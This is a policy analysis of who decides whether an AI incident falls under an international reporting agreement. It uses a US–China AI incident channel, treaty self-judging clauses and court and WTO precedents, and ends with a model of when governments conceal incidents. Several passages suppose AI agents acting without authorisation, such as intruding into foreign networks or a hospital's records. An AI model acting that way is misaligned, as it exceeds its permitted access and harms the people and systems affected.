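# Who decides whether an AI incident falls under an international reporting or audit agreement

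## The question of scope, and the US–China AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Neither government has published a definition of an incident. If an AI system built in one country broke into a computer network in the other, officials on both sides would have to decide whether the channel covers it, and no public document gives either side the authority to make the final decision.

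Governments have long promised one another to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, or to let inspectors into chemical plants. Every such promise has a scope, which is the set of events, systems or sites it covers. A scope dispute occurs when the parties disagree about whether something falls within that set. A government that does not want to report or admit inspectors can always say that the case is outside the scope of its promise.

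### One channel, two names

The agreement came out of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each side published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time. Tulsa Today reprinted it with light changes as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September.

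| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Agreement on the name | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies" | No such item |

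Apart from the noun, the passages on the dialogue and the channel are nearly identical. Negotiators probably agreed on the rest of the wording and let each government choose the noun.

The American name dated from three days earlier, when Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, as The Straits Times reported in *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. After the talks, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", but did not confirm or deny that Xi had adopted the term.

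On the plainest reading, "superintelligence" is another name for AI, and the choice of word does not affect the channel's scope. ChinaTechNews.com, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), wrote that super intelligence simply refers to AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke at the United Nations of "superintelligence" as the technology formerly known as AI, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*. But the same article notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and that academics use the term for machines that do not yet exist. Under that definition, no SI incident has ever occurred.

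An American official could more plausibly defend a milder narrowing than the academic sense. The White House applied its new term to "the applicable emerging technologies", and "applicable" presumably excludes some technologies. A government that wanted to keep an event out of the channel could call the system involved routine automation. China could point to the broader word in its own list, but Washington did not issue that list.

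The two governments had already used vague wording to cover a disagreement once in 2026. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the governments had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" at their May summit while defining it differently. It also pointed to "non-sensitive goods", the category of trade on which a new joint board was to work. That phrase allowed bargaining over farm products and energy but kept advanced chips and AI out of the discussion. Loose wording of this kind makes agreement possible, but leaves the disagreement to be settled when someone has to apply it.

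### From the first talks to Shenzhen

Disagreement about the subject spoiled an earlier attempt at talks, when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. The two governments did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was very good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

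US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on chips out of the talks. According to the Arabic-language site Arab48, in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent said the risks under discussion included cyberattacks by non-state groups and misbehaviour by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision).

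Neither government put any of this into the September texts, which refer only to "incidents". A test of seriousness reappeared on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, paraphrased him as describing prompt warnings about serious incidents involving AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the scope as serious incidents involving "each country's superintelligence models". Both wordings are second-hand, and perhaps nobody chose them carefully, but they cover different events. If a French model running in a Shanghai data centre disrupted an American port, the incident would fall under Sputnik's wording but not EconoTimes'.

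Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle leaves open when one government should warn the other. BigGo Finance's unsigned summary, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into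 a definition, but it deserves little weight until a government text confirms it. The next opportunity should be the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected the two presidents to meet again.

The September texts leave large gaps. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed at the time that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what notifications each side would give. In mid-November, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, was still asking in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". He suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents.

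Past practice gives no obvious default for who should sit at each end of the channel. In the earlier AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's science ministry, its internet regulator and other agencies played supporting parts, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury secretary took the proposal to a vice premier who handles trade. China's foreign ministry also listed a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. An incident that began in a military laboratory might fall under the military channel, the AI channel, or both.

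The September texts set out no duties after an alert. They set no deadline or minimum content for a warning, and they give the government that receives one no right to ask questions. Read strictly, the texts say that the two governments agreed to establish the channel, but they contain no promise to use it.

### What should trigger a notice

Three analysts who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an unintended cyberattack by an AI system that puts a hospital out of action. His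 colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought an incident that affected nuclear command systems, or something equally critical, should reach both leaders quickly.

Under Triolo's test, a certain kind of conduct triggers a notice even if it causes no damage, while Chan's test requires a certain level of harm. An agent that strayed into a Chinese government server, read a few files and left would require a notice under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. Sisson's second category raises another problem, because a government is unlikely to use the channel to announce its own attack. For deliberate attacks, the channel could serve mainly to warn about criminals and other private groups, as Bessent had framed it before the summit.

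The choice depends on what the channel is for. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quoted from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered a case like the OpenAI agents' intrusions of 2026 in which the United States and China were on opposite sides. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A Chinese scholar whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarised also feared that a malfunctioning system could look like an attack. She recommended talks on terminology and a mechanism for communicating about incidents. If the channel is meant to prevent that misreading, a threshold of serious harm is too high, because a harmless intrusion into a power grid's control network could frighten the country that found it more than a costly failure at a retailer would.

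Others doubt that the channel will amount to much. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said September's thin results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, though he thought dialogue could still build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considered a conversation about risk the realistic short-term goal. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for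 AI incidents* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the wider truce.

Most of these doubts concern political will, so better drafting would not resolve them, but it might resolve two that Triolo raised. He thought each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot share information it does not have. Only then could the two countries agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

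### What the parties to a scope dispute disagree about

The US–China channel is a reporting agreement, under which a party tells the others about certain events. Under an audit agreement, a party lets others examine something, such as a model, a data centre or a company's records. Bessent hopes the two countries will exchange best practices for testing models before release, but this would not make the channel an audit agreement, since governments can compare testing methods without giving each other access to any models.

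Scope disputes can be harder to detect under a reporting agreement than under an audit agreement. In an audit dispute, one party asks to see a system and the other refuses, so both know what they disagree about, and usually nothing has gone wrong yet. Under a reporting agreement, the question of scope arises after an incident, when time is already short, and the party that would object to silence may not know that anything has happened. One government can therefore decide the question in its own favour without the other ever learning that it arose.

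"Is this event covered?" is really three questions. Suppose the US and China had promised to report any incident in which an AI system, acting without authorisation, causes serious harm. A hospital in Chengdu then loses its patient records for nine hours, and investigators trace the intrusion to servers that an American company rents.

Someone first has to decide what the agreement's words mean. "Without authorisation" might refer to permission from the company that ran the system or from the hospital it affected. "Harm" might or might not include delays in treatment that injured nobody. Someone then has to establish the facts, including whether an AI agent or a human intruder got into the records, whether anyone told the agent to do so, and how many patients waited. Finally, someone has to judge whether the facts fit the words. Two officials could share a definition and accept the same logs,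 and still disagree about whether nine hours without records is serious.

It is useful to keep these questions separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The difference between "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" is a dispute about meaning, which a page of careful drafting could settle. Better drafting would not help if a government accepted the whole definition but denied that any agent of its companies was ever in the hospital's network. A party that controls the facts is often in the stronger position, because it can deny the event without having to argue about the treaty.

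In most AI incidents one side has that control from the start. The notifying party is the state that would have to report, usually the one where the incident began or whose developer's system was involved. The affected party is the state where the harm or intrusion occurred, or may yet occur. The hospital in Chengdu may notice that its records are gone before anyone in America does. But the traffic it sees comes from a rented server and looks much the same whether a person or an agent sent it. The developer has the evidence that would tell them apart: the instructions the system received, the record of its actions, and the identity of the model. The developer's government learns of this evidence next, if its laws or its contacts with the company are good enough. The affected party generally learns of it last, and hears what the notifying party chooses to pass on.

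Whatever the method of deciding, a party may fail to report a covered event or may report one that the agreement does not cover. If a covered event goes unreported, the affected party cannot repair the weakness or look for other victims, and it may mistake an accident for an attack. A report outside the agreement's scope may expose a vulnerability that others can exploit, reveal what an unreleased model can do, or be taken as an admission of fault. If there are too many such reports, the recipients will stop paying attention.

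A missed report mostly harms the affected party, while an excess report mostly burdens the notifying party, so the two will want different reporting thresholds even if both are honest. Raising the threshold reduces excess reports but produces more missed ones. Excess reports are also easier to count, because each leaves a record when it arrives, while a missed report leaves one only if somebody finds out later. A government that reviews its own experience with a channel will therefore tend to conclude that it reports too much. Audit agreements are open to the same two errors, since inspectors may fail to reach a system that the agreement covers or may gain access to one that it does not.

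International agreements settle scope disputes in four ways, often in combination:

- Each party can judge for itself, sometimes under a self-judging clause, which is treaty wording such as "which it considers necessary" that leaves the decision to the party concerned.
- The parties can agree on definitions in advance, with thresholds or lists precise enough that officials have little left to argue about when an event occurs.
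- They can hold a joint inquiry, in which investigators from both sides examine the evidence together.
- They can hand the question to a person or body that neither of them controls, whose answer may bind them or only advise them.

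## Clauses that let each party judge for itself

A few words in a treaty can let one party decide for itself whether an incident must be reported. Suppose the United States and China agreed to report AI incidents except where withholding a report was "necessary" for national security. A court hearing a complaint could decide for itself whether withholding the report had been necessary. If the exception instead applied whenever a party "considers" withholding a report "necessary", the court would have to start from the government's own opinion, and might have no power to look beyond it.

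Governments have written self-judging clauses since at least 1890, when Guatemala and El Salvador agreed to arbitrate their disputes, except any that either country thought would compromise its own independence. The wording has varied a good deal since then.

| Wording | Where it appears | Who decides, on the face of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests | US–Nicaragua friendship treaty, 1956 | Any court with jurisdiction |
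| Action "which it considers necessary" | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, 1947 | The party |
| "as determined by the United States of America" | US acceptance of the International Court of Justice, 1946 | The party |
| The tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | US–Peru trade agreement, 2006 | The party, and the tribunal must agree |

For decades courts avoided ruling on how much such words exclude. The early cases concerned whether a court could hear the dispute at all.

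### The eight words and the Norwegian bonds

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states consent. A state can consent in advance by making a standing declaration that it accepts the court's jurisdiction towards any state that has done the same. President Truman's declaration reached the United Nations on 26 August 1946, according to *The United States Accepts the Optional Clause*. It excluded disputes essentially within American domestic jurisdiction. LeGro recounts that the Senate had added Senator Tom Connally's phrase "as determined by the United States of America" to that exclusion.

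The eight words conflicted with Article 36(6) of the ICJ's Statute, under which the Court decides any dispute about its own jurisdiction. Every court needs this rule, because otherwise a defendant could end any case by declaring that the court had no power to hear it. Connally's reservation allowed a defendant to do that whenever it classed the dispute as domestic.

France adopted much the same formula, and Norway later used it against France. French investors held Norwegian bonds, the oldest from 1885, which in their view entitled them to payment in gold. Norway's central bank had stopped exchanging its notes for gold, and a 1923 law let debtors request a postponement if a creditor refused payment in the notes. After thirty years of diplomatic letters, France sued. Norway had no self-judging reservation of its own, but the court has jurisdiction only where both states' declarations accept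 it, so Norway could rely on the French reservation. It declared the dispute domestic. In *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the ICJ found by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction. It did not examine whether the reservation was valid, because neither side had questioned it. Basdevant, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*, accepted that a state might put forward its own opinion as final, but seriously doubted that the majority had read Norway's position correctly.

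In *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, the British judge Lauterpacht (1957) agreed that the court had no jurisdiction, but on the more radical ground that the French declaration had never been a valid acceptance. He wrote that governments may reduce a court's jurisdiction to almost nothing, but the court must decide whether a case falls within what remains. He also objected that a state has undertaken no obligation if it alone determines the extent of that obligation, and he called such a text "a declaration of a political principle and purpose".

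Lauterpacht rejected the argument that the duty to act in good faith limits this freedom, though he had held a similar view in 1953. Norway itself had conceded such a limit in its pleadings, saying that a government that invoked the reservation in a plainly international case would be abusing its rights and that the court could proceed anyway. Lauterpacht argued that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if some impartial body can find whether the state has kept it, and the drafters of these reservations had deliberately kept that finding for themselves. The category of domestic disputes was also too broad. States mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws, so a government could call nearly any dispute domestic without facing a convincing charge of bad faith.

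Switzerland made the good-faith argument against the United States in the 1959 Interhandel case, which concerned company assets that the United States had seized as enemy property during the Second World War. Switzerland argued that an arbitrary use of the reservation would have no legal effect. The ICJ dismissed the claim because the company had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts, and it did not rule on the reservation.

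The United States then faced the same defence in the ICJ's *Aerial Incident of 27 July 1955 (United States of America v. Bulgaria)*, which it brought after Bulgarian air defences destroyed an aircraft, killing several Americans. Bulgaria invoked the United States' own Connally reservation, just as Norway had invoked the French one. American lawyers first replied that the reservation did not permit an arbitrary decision made in bad faith. In 1960 they withdrew that argument and wrote that a determination that a matter was domestic was an absolute bar to jurisdiction, however arbitrary. The United States dropped the case, in effect giving up a claim for its dead citizens to keep judges from reviewing its own determinations under the reservation.

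An editorial comment, *United States Should Accept by a New Declaration the General Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1986), objected that the reservation gave defendants almost unlimited power to avoid American suits. Similarly, any clause in a reporting agreement that let Washington decide for itself whether to withhold an incident would let Beijing do the same.

### When the text is silent

The Connally reservation explicitly let one party decide, but many treaties have a security exception that doesn't specify who decides whether it applies. In the early twentieth century, lawyers widely accepted that each state decided this for itself.

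In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), a case about American support for armed rebels, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that it could decide whether a party's measures were necessary for its security. The United States had relied on the friendship treaty between the two countries, which did not rule out measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The judges compared this wording with the exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a party "considers necessary". Because the friendship treaty did not include the word "considers", necessity was not purely a matter for the party's own judgment.

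Tribunals applied the same presumption to Argentina after its financial crisis of 2001–02. Foreign investors sued under investment treaties, and Argentina claimed that a similarly worded exception in its treaty with the United States let it judge for itself whether the exception applied. The tribunal in CMS v. Argentina (2005) rejected this claim because states that want such a right write it into the treaty, and later tribunals agreed. Schill and Briese (2009) defend the presumption in *If the State Considers*. They argue that a state that takes on an obligation has chosen to cooperate, so nobody should presume that it kept a unilateral right to stop cooperating.

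The US–China texts of September 2026 do not use the word "considers", which would signal that each party judges for itself. Under the Nicaragua presumption, neither government could therefore claim the right to decide alone merely because an incident touched its security. But the presumption only limits exceptions to a duty, and the published texts contain no duty to notify. If the two governments write one, the American drafters will know this case law well. After 1986 the United States made explicit self-judging wording standard in its investment treaties.

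### A refusal to share information

In Djibouti v. France (2008), the ICJ ruled for the first time on the limits of an explicit self-judging clause. The case is a close precedent for a situation in which a government refuses to hand over its record of what an AI system did.

Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate seconded to Djibouti's Ministry of Justice, died in Djibouti in 1995. Djibouti's investigators concluded that he had killed himself and closed the case in 2003. A French investigation pointed to connections with senior Djiboutian officials. Djibouti then reopened its own inquiry. In November 2004 it asked for the 35-volume French file through a letter rogatory, a formal request for evidence from one country's courts to another's.

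A convention of 1986 promised "the widest measure of mutual assistance" but allowed exceptions. *Declaration of Judge Keith* (Keith, 2008) quotes the full list, which uses self-judging words for only some of them. A state could decide for itself whether to refuse help with an offence that it "considers a political offence". It could also refuse if the act was not a crime in both countries, which anyone could check. France relied on Article 2(c), which allowed a refusal if the state "considers that execution of the request is likely to prejudice" its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Article 17 separately required that reasons "be given for any refusal of mutual assistance."

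In January 2005 a senior official at the French justice ministry wrote that he had asked for all steps to be taken to get the requested copy to Djibouti by the end of February. But under French law the decision was up to the investigating judge, Sophie Clément, and on 8 February she refused in an internal document that Djibouti did not see. In June the French ambassador wrote that France was "not in a position to comply with this request". The letter contained no reason, and Djibouti did not write back to ask for one. Djibouti learned Clément's reasons in July 2007, from France's written pleadings.

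The judges again had to decide jurisdiction first, and their ruling shows that a state that consents case by case still cannot decide afterwards what it consented to. France had consented to this one case by letter, then argued that its consent covered only the dispute about the file. The judges interpreted the letter themselves and found that it also covered French summonses to Djibouti's president and two of his officials, but not the arrest warrants that followed.

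In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), France told the ICJ that it had exclusive discretion under Article 2(c). Djibouti accepted that the discretion was wide but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith, since otherwise either party could deprive the convention of effect at will. The court held that France had "a very considerable discretion" but remained under the general duty to perform treaties in good faith. It checked whether the person who refused had authority under French law and whether her reasons were of the kind that Article 2(c) allows. In this kind of review, called good-faith review, the court asks whether the state used its judgment honestly and for the clause's purpose, but does not decide whether that judgment was correct.

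The ICJ found that France met the test. It accepted Clément's authority, which a Paris appeal court had confirmed. She had refused on security grounds, writing that the file contained intelligence documents which ministries had declassified for her, and that sending them to a foreign authority would compromise the country's fundamental interests and the security of its agents. The ICJ judges noted that her document did not make clear why she could not send part of the file, but they did not pursue the point.

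Keith agreed with the outcome but thought that his colleagues had not looked closely enough. The sensitive material consisted of 25 documents, about 50 pages, in a file of 35 volumes. The defence minister had written that he did not oppose handing over part of it. France's lawyer told the court that sensitive information ran through the whole file, but acknowledged that he had not seen the documents. Clément had not assessed what harm any particular document would do, and she had complained that Djibouti's investigation looked like an abuse of process, which was unrelated to security. Keith thought that good faith requires the decision maker to leave out irrelevant grounds and to consider partial disclosure. He insisted that a court can check both without making its own assessment of France's security.

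The difference could decide a case about an AI incident. Suppose a developer's log runs to thousands of entries, and three of them expose an unrepaired weakness in a government system. Under the majority's approach, the government could probably lawfully withhold the entire log because of those three entries. Keith would expect it to consider removing them and sending the rest. The majority's approach is the precedent, although Keith's fits better with a promise of the widest possible assistance.

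France did lose on the duty to give reasons. It argued that Djibouti had learned the reasons anyway, from the press and then from the litigation. The ICJ answered that a state does not meet a duty to notify its reasons when the other side comes across them in court papers many months later. France also claimed, but could not prove, that it had sent a letter in May 2005 citing Article 2(c). The judges held that even this letter would have been insufficient without some brief further explanation. An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and the requesting state see whether it could change its request to avoid the problem. Keith added that having to write reasons disciplines the official who decides.

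France faced few consequences for failing to give its reasons in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008). The ICJ treated the two articles as separate obligations, so France could still rely on the exception. According to the court's press release, the finding of a violation was itself appropriate satisfaction. The court did not order France to publish its reasons because, International Law Observer notes, they were already public. It also did not order France to give Djibouti the file. Drafters who want a stronger duty to give reasons could provide that a state loses the exception if it gives none. The judges observed that the parties to the 1986 convention would have written such a link into it if they had wanted one.

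### The trade panels

The first ruling on the GATT exception that the ICJ had used for contrast in 1986 came in 2019. The exception protects action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only if the action concerns nuclear materials or arms traffic, or if the country took it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the agreement, had long preferred to settle such disputes by diplomacy.

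Ukraine complained in 2016 about Russian restrictions on the transit of its goods, part of the exchange of sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea. Russia claimed sole discretion and denied that the panel had jurisdiction. The United States, taking part as a third country, argued that no legal criteria existed by which anyone could judge a member's view of its own security. In Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) the panel rejected both positions and set out a test:

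1. The panel decides whether it has jurisdiction, and a member cannot remove it by invoking the exception.
2. The panel decides objectively whether there is a war, an emergency or another of the listed circumstances.
3. The member names its essential security interests in good faith, and gives enough reasons to show that they are genuine.
4. The measure must meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests.
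5. The member alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

Russia passed every step and praised the report. The United States called it seriously flawed.

A year later, in Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia, a panel applied the test to an identical exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and accepted only part of Saudi Arabia's defense. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar and had prevented a Qatari broadcaster, beIN, from hiring Saudi lawyers to act against a pirate channel. The panel found it plausible that this protected Saudi security interests, since Saudi policy was to end all contact with Qataris. But Saudi Arabia had also declined to prosecute the pirates, and the panel could not see how prosecuting them would have required any Saudi body to deal with a Qatari. It therefore rejected the defense on that point, the first time an international tribunal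 had rejected a government's use of an explicit self-judging clause.

In December 2022 further panels ruled against the United States, in cases brought by China and others, over the 25% steel and 10% aluminium tariffs it had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The panels found that the tariffs were not imposed during a war or other emergency in international relations, so the United States lost at the second step, on a part of the clause that was never self-judging. A list of circumstances that a tribunal can check may therefore restrain a government more than a duty of good faith does.

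The United States rejected the reports, insisted that the WTO cannot review questions of national security, and announced that it would keep the tariffs. It then appealed. The WTO's appeal body has lacked the members to hear cases since late 2019, so the appeal left the reports without binding force. Saudi Arabia's earlier appeal in the Qatari case had the same effect. The Trump and Biden administrations both held this position on national security, and the United States would likely take it again in talks about AI.

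### Clauses that bar review

Some governments have tried to stop tribunals from reviewing whether a party invoked an exception in good faith. The US–Peru trade agreement of 2006 has the usual words "that it considers necessary", and adds a footnote requiring that the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" if a party invokes it in arbitration. American agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea contain similar footnotes. The timing suggests a reaction to the Argentine cases. In one of them, LG&E v. Argentina, the tribunal remarked that it could have reviewed even a self-judging clause for good faith. Later treaties without the United States, such as the Australia–Korea agreement of 2014, also include the footnote.

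In India's more elaborate version, an annex to its 2018 investment treaty with Belarus makes any decision to invoke the security exception "non-justiciable" and forbids tribunals to review it, even when they are only assessing compensation. In 2017 India and Bangladesh issued a joint note that interpreted their 2009 treaty the same way, so governments can add such a bar to an agreement already in force.

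Lawyers still dispute whether these words exclude every check. Even with the footnote, a state that invokes the exception owes good faith under general treaty law, but the tribunal may have no power to find that it broke that duty. Lauterpacht described this position in 1957. By contrast, other governments have recently expressly banned arbitrary use of the exception in their investment treaties. So far, the bars on review seem to appear only in trade and investment agreements, where governments have worried most about the reach of tribunals.

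### The price of joining

Defenders of self-judging clauses argue that states would make fewer agreements without them. Schill and Briese call the clauses a safety valve because they let a state take on binding duties but set them aside in the rare case where its essential interests are at stake. They also warn that a state already in a dispute may be tempted to use its discretion more widely than the parties first expected.

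Lauterpacht opposed self-judging clauses, but one of his conclusions supports their defenders. He found that the court could not strike out the self-judging words in the French declaration and keep the rest, because France had treated them as perhaps the crucial limit on its commitment. If that is right, France would probably have made no declaration without those words, and the US Senate would probably not have approved the American declaration in 1946 without similar ones.

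Most governments have not needed this inducement. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that accept the court's jurisdiction in advance. Only ten states besides the United States ever used a formula like Connally's, and five still do. But neither the United States nor China is among the 74, and an AI agreement needs those two more than any others. The American example is also awkward for the defenders. The Connally reservation may have persuaded the United States to accept the court's jurisdiction, but in October 1985, while Nicaragua's case was pending, the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance, even though the reservation was still in place.

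Defenders of these clauses can also point out that governments were reluctant to invoke them for most of the period after 1945. Such restraint is easier to expect when a government invokes the clause publicly against a known opponent. Under a reporting agreement, a government can use the exception by staying silent, and it may have its own motives for doing so.

The danger of such a clause depends mainly on how much of the duty it can exempt. The French reservation could cover nearly any dispute. Article 2(c) was much less dangerous, because most requests for evidence in criminal cases have nothing to do with national security. An AI incident agreement would be closer to the French reservation. Bessent proposed notification of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. If the same agreement excused a party from reporting whatever it considers harmful to its national security,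 a party could invoke the exception for any reportable incident. A narrower clause could let each party judge what to leave out of a notice, but not whether to send one.

### If a government called an AI incident a security matter

Suppose the two countries had a binding agreement to report serious incidents and answer requests for evidence, unless a party "considers" that disclosure would harm its essential security. The agreement would also require reasons for any refusal and allow a tribunal to hear complaints. The hospital in Chengdu loses its records, China asks for the developer's logs, and the United States refuses.

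Good-faith review would rule out a refusal that gave no reasons or merely cited the clause, one made by an official without the authority to make it, and one whose stated ground was to spare the developer embarrassment. Under the trade panels' plausibility test, it would probably also rule out a refusal unrelated to the danger. Washington could plausibly withhold details of how the model finds weaknesses in software, but it would struggle to explain how confirming when the intrusion ended could endanger anyone.

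The tribunal would accept an honest exaggeration, and in most cases a well-written pretext, because it does not reassess the danger itself. The ICJ accepted Clément's reasons even though nobody showed it that the whole file was sensitive, and American lawyers could likewise describe a log that no judge would read. Review also happens only if somebody has requested the information. Djibouti knew that the French file existed, but the hospital may not know that an AI agent was involved. Djibouti also waited from its request in November 2004 until June 2008 for a judgment, while other hospitals running the same software would need a warning within days.

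No court has this power over the US–China channel. The September texts name no tribunal, and WTO panels hear only trade complaints. Either government could consent to a single case, as France did, though it is hard to imagine one doing so over a security incident. The remaining restraints are a government's sense of duty, its reputation abroad and public opinion, which those who wrote the 1940s reservations said they would rely on. The affected party can also stop sending its own notices to punish the other's silence, but both sides would then know less.

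A duty to give reasons would be useful even without a judge. The government that receives the reasons can narrow its request or ask for a summary, and it can compare them with its own investigators' findings.

The choice between "necessary" and "considers necessary" would matter too. Lauterpacht pointed out that treaties can bind states without giving any court the power to interpret them, because neither party has a right to impose its reading on the other. If the exception lets the United States stay silent when silence is necessary, China can reject the American reading and treat the silence as a breach. If it lets the United States stay silent when it considers silence necessary, China would have to argue that the United States did not believe its own claim, and the United States would hold most of the evidence for that.

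## Whether a party will report what only it knows

Suppose the US–China channel did require reporting, and an American company told Washington that one of its agents had caused the failure at the Chengdu hospital. China does not know this. Whatever the treaty's wording, Washington will probably weigh the disadvantages of reporting against those of staying silent.

### When silence pays

Call the cost of reporting C. It includes embarrassment, claims for compensation and the risk of revealing what an unreleased model can do. Let p be the chance that the other side finds out anyway, and L the added loss if it catches the government concealing the incident. A government that cares only about these costs reports when

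C < p × L

In an invented example, reporting an incident would cost Washington the equivalent of $20 million, while being caught not reporting it would cost $100 million in retaliation and lost trust. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, silence has an expected cost of $10 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so Washington stays silent. The table starts from this case and changes the terms.

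| Situation (all figures invented, in millions of dollars) | C | p | L | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Silence |
| Discovery becomes likelier | 20 | 30% | 100 | 30 | Report |
| Discovery becomes costlier | 20 | 10% | 250 | 25 | Report |
| The recipient must keep reports confidential | 5 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Report |
| Discovery becomes likelier, but the agreement's scope is vague | 20 | 30% | 40 | 12 | Silence |

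The last row shows why the agreement's scope matters even where no court will rule on it. If the agreement defines incidents vaguely, a government caught withholding a report can say it honestly thought the event was not covered. That excuse reduces L, so the government may stay silent even when discovery is fairly likely.

Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for a better chance of discovery. If the chance of discovery, p, were 1%, the penalty, L, would have to exceed $2 billion before Washington reported, and China could not credibly threaten a penalty that large over one hospital's records.

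The model is simplified. Nobody knows p in advance, and the official who estimates it may be the one a report would embarrass. The government bears C at once, while L may fall on its successors or on nobody. The government can also wait to report until discovery begins to look certain, so late reports should be at least as common as permanent concealment.

### When everything gets reported

Raising L can cause over-reporting if the notification threshold is low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement covers any unauthorised contact between an AI agent and a foreign network, and American companies record 1,000 such contacts a month. Each notice costs $1,000 to prepare. One contact in 1,000 turns out to be serious, and failing to report a serious one costs $10 million. Omitting any one notice therefore has an expected cost of $10,000, so Washington sends all 1,000.

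If the Chinese office can examine only 50 notices a month and picks them at random, it has a one in twenty chance of reading the serious one in time. A competent office would sort the notices first, but it would have to rely on the sender's descriptions. A government that wanted to hide an incident could bury the notice of it among the others and still comply fully with the agreement.

### The alarm at Forsmark

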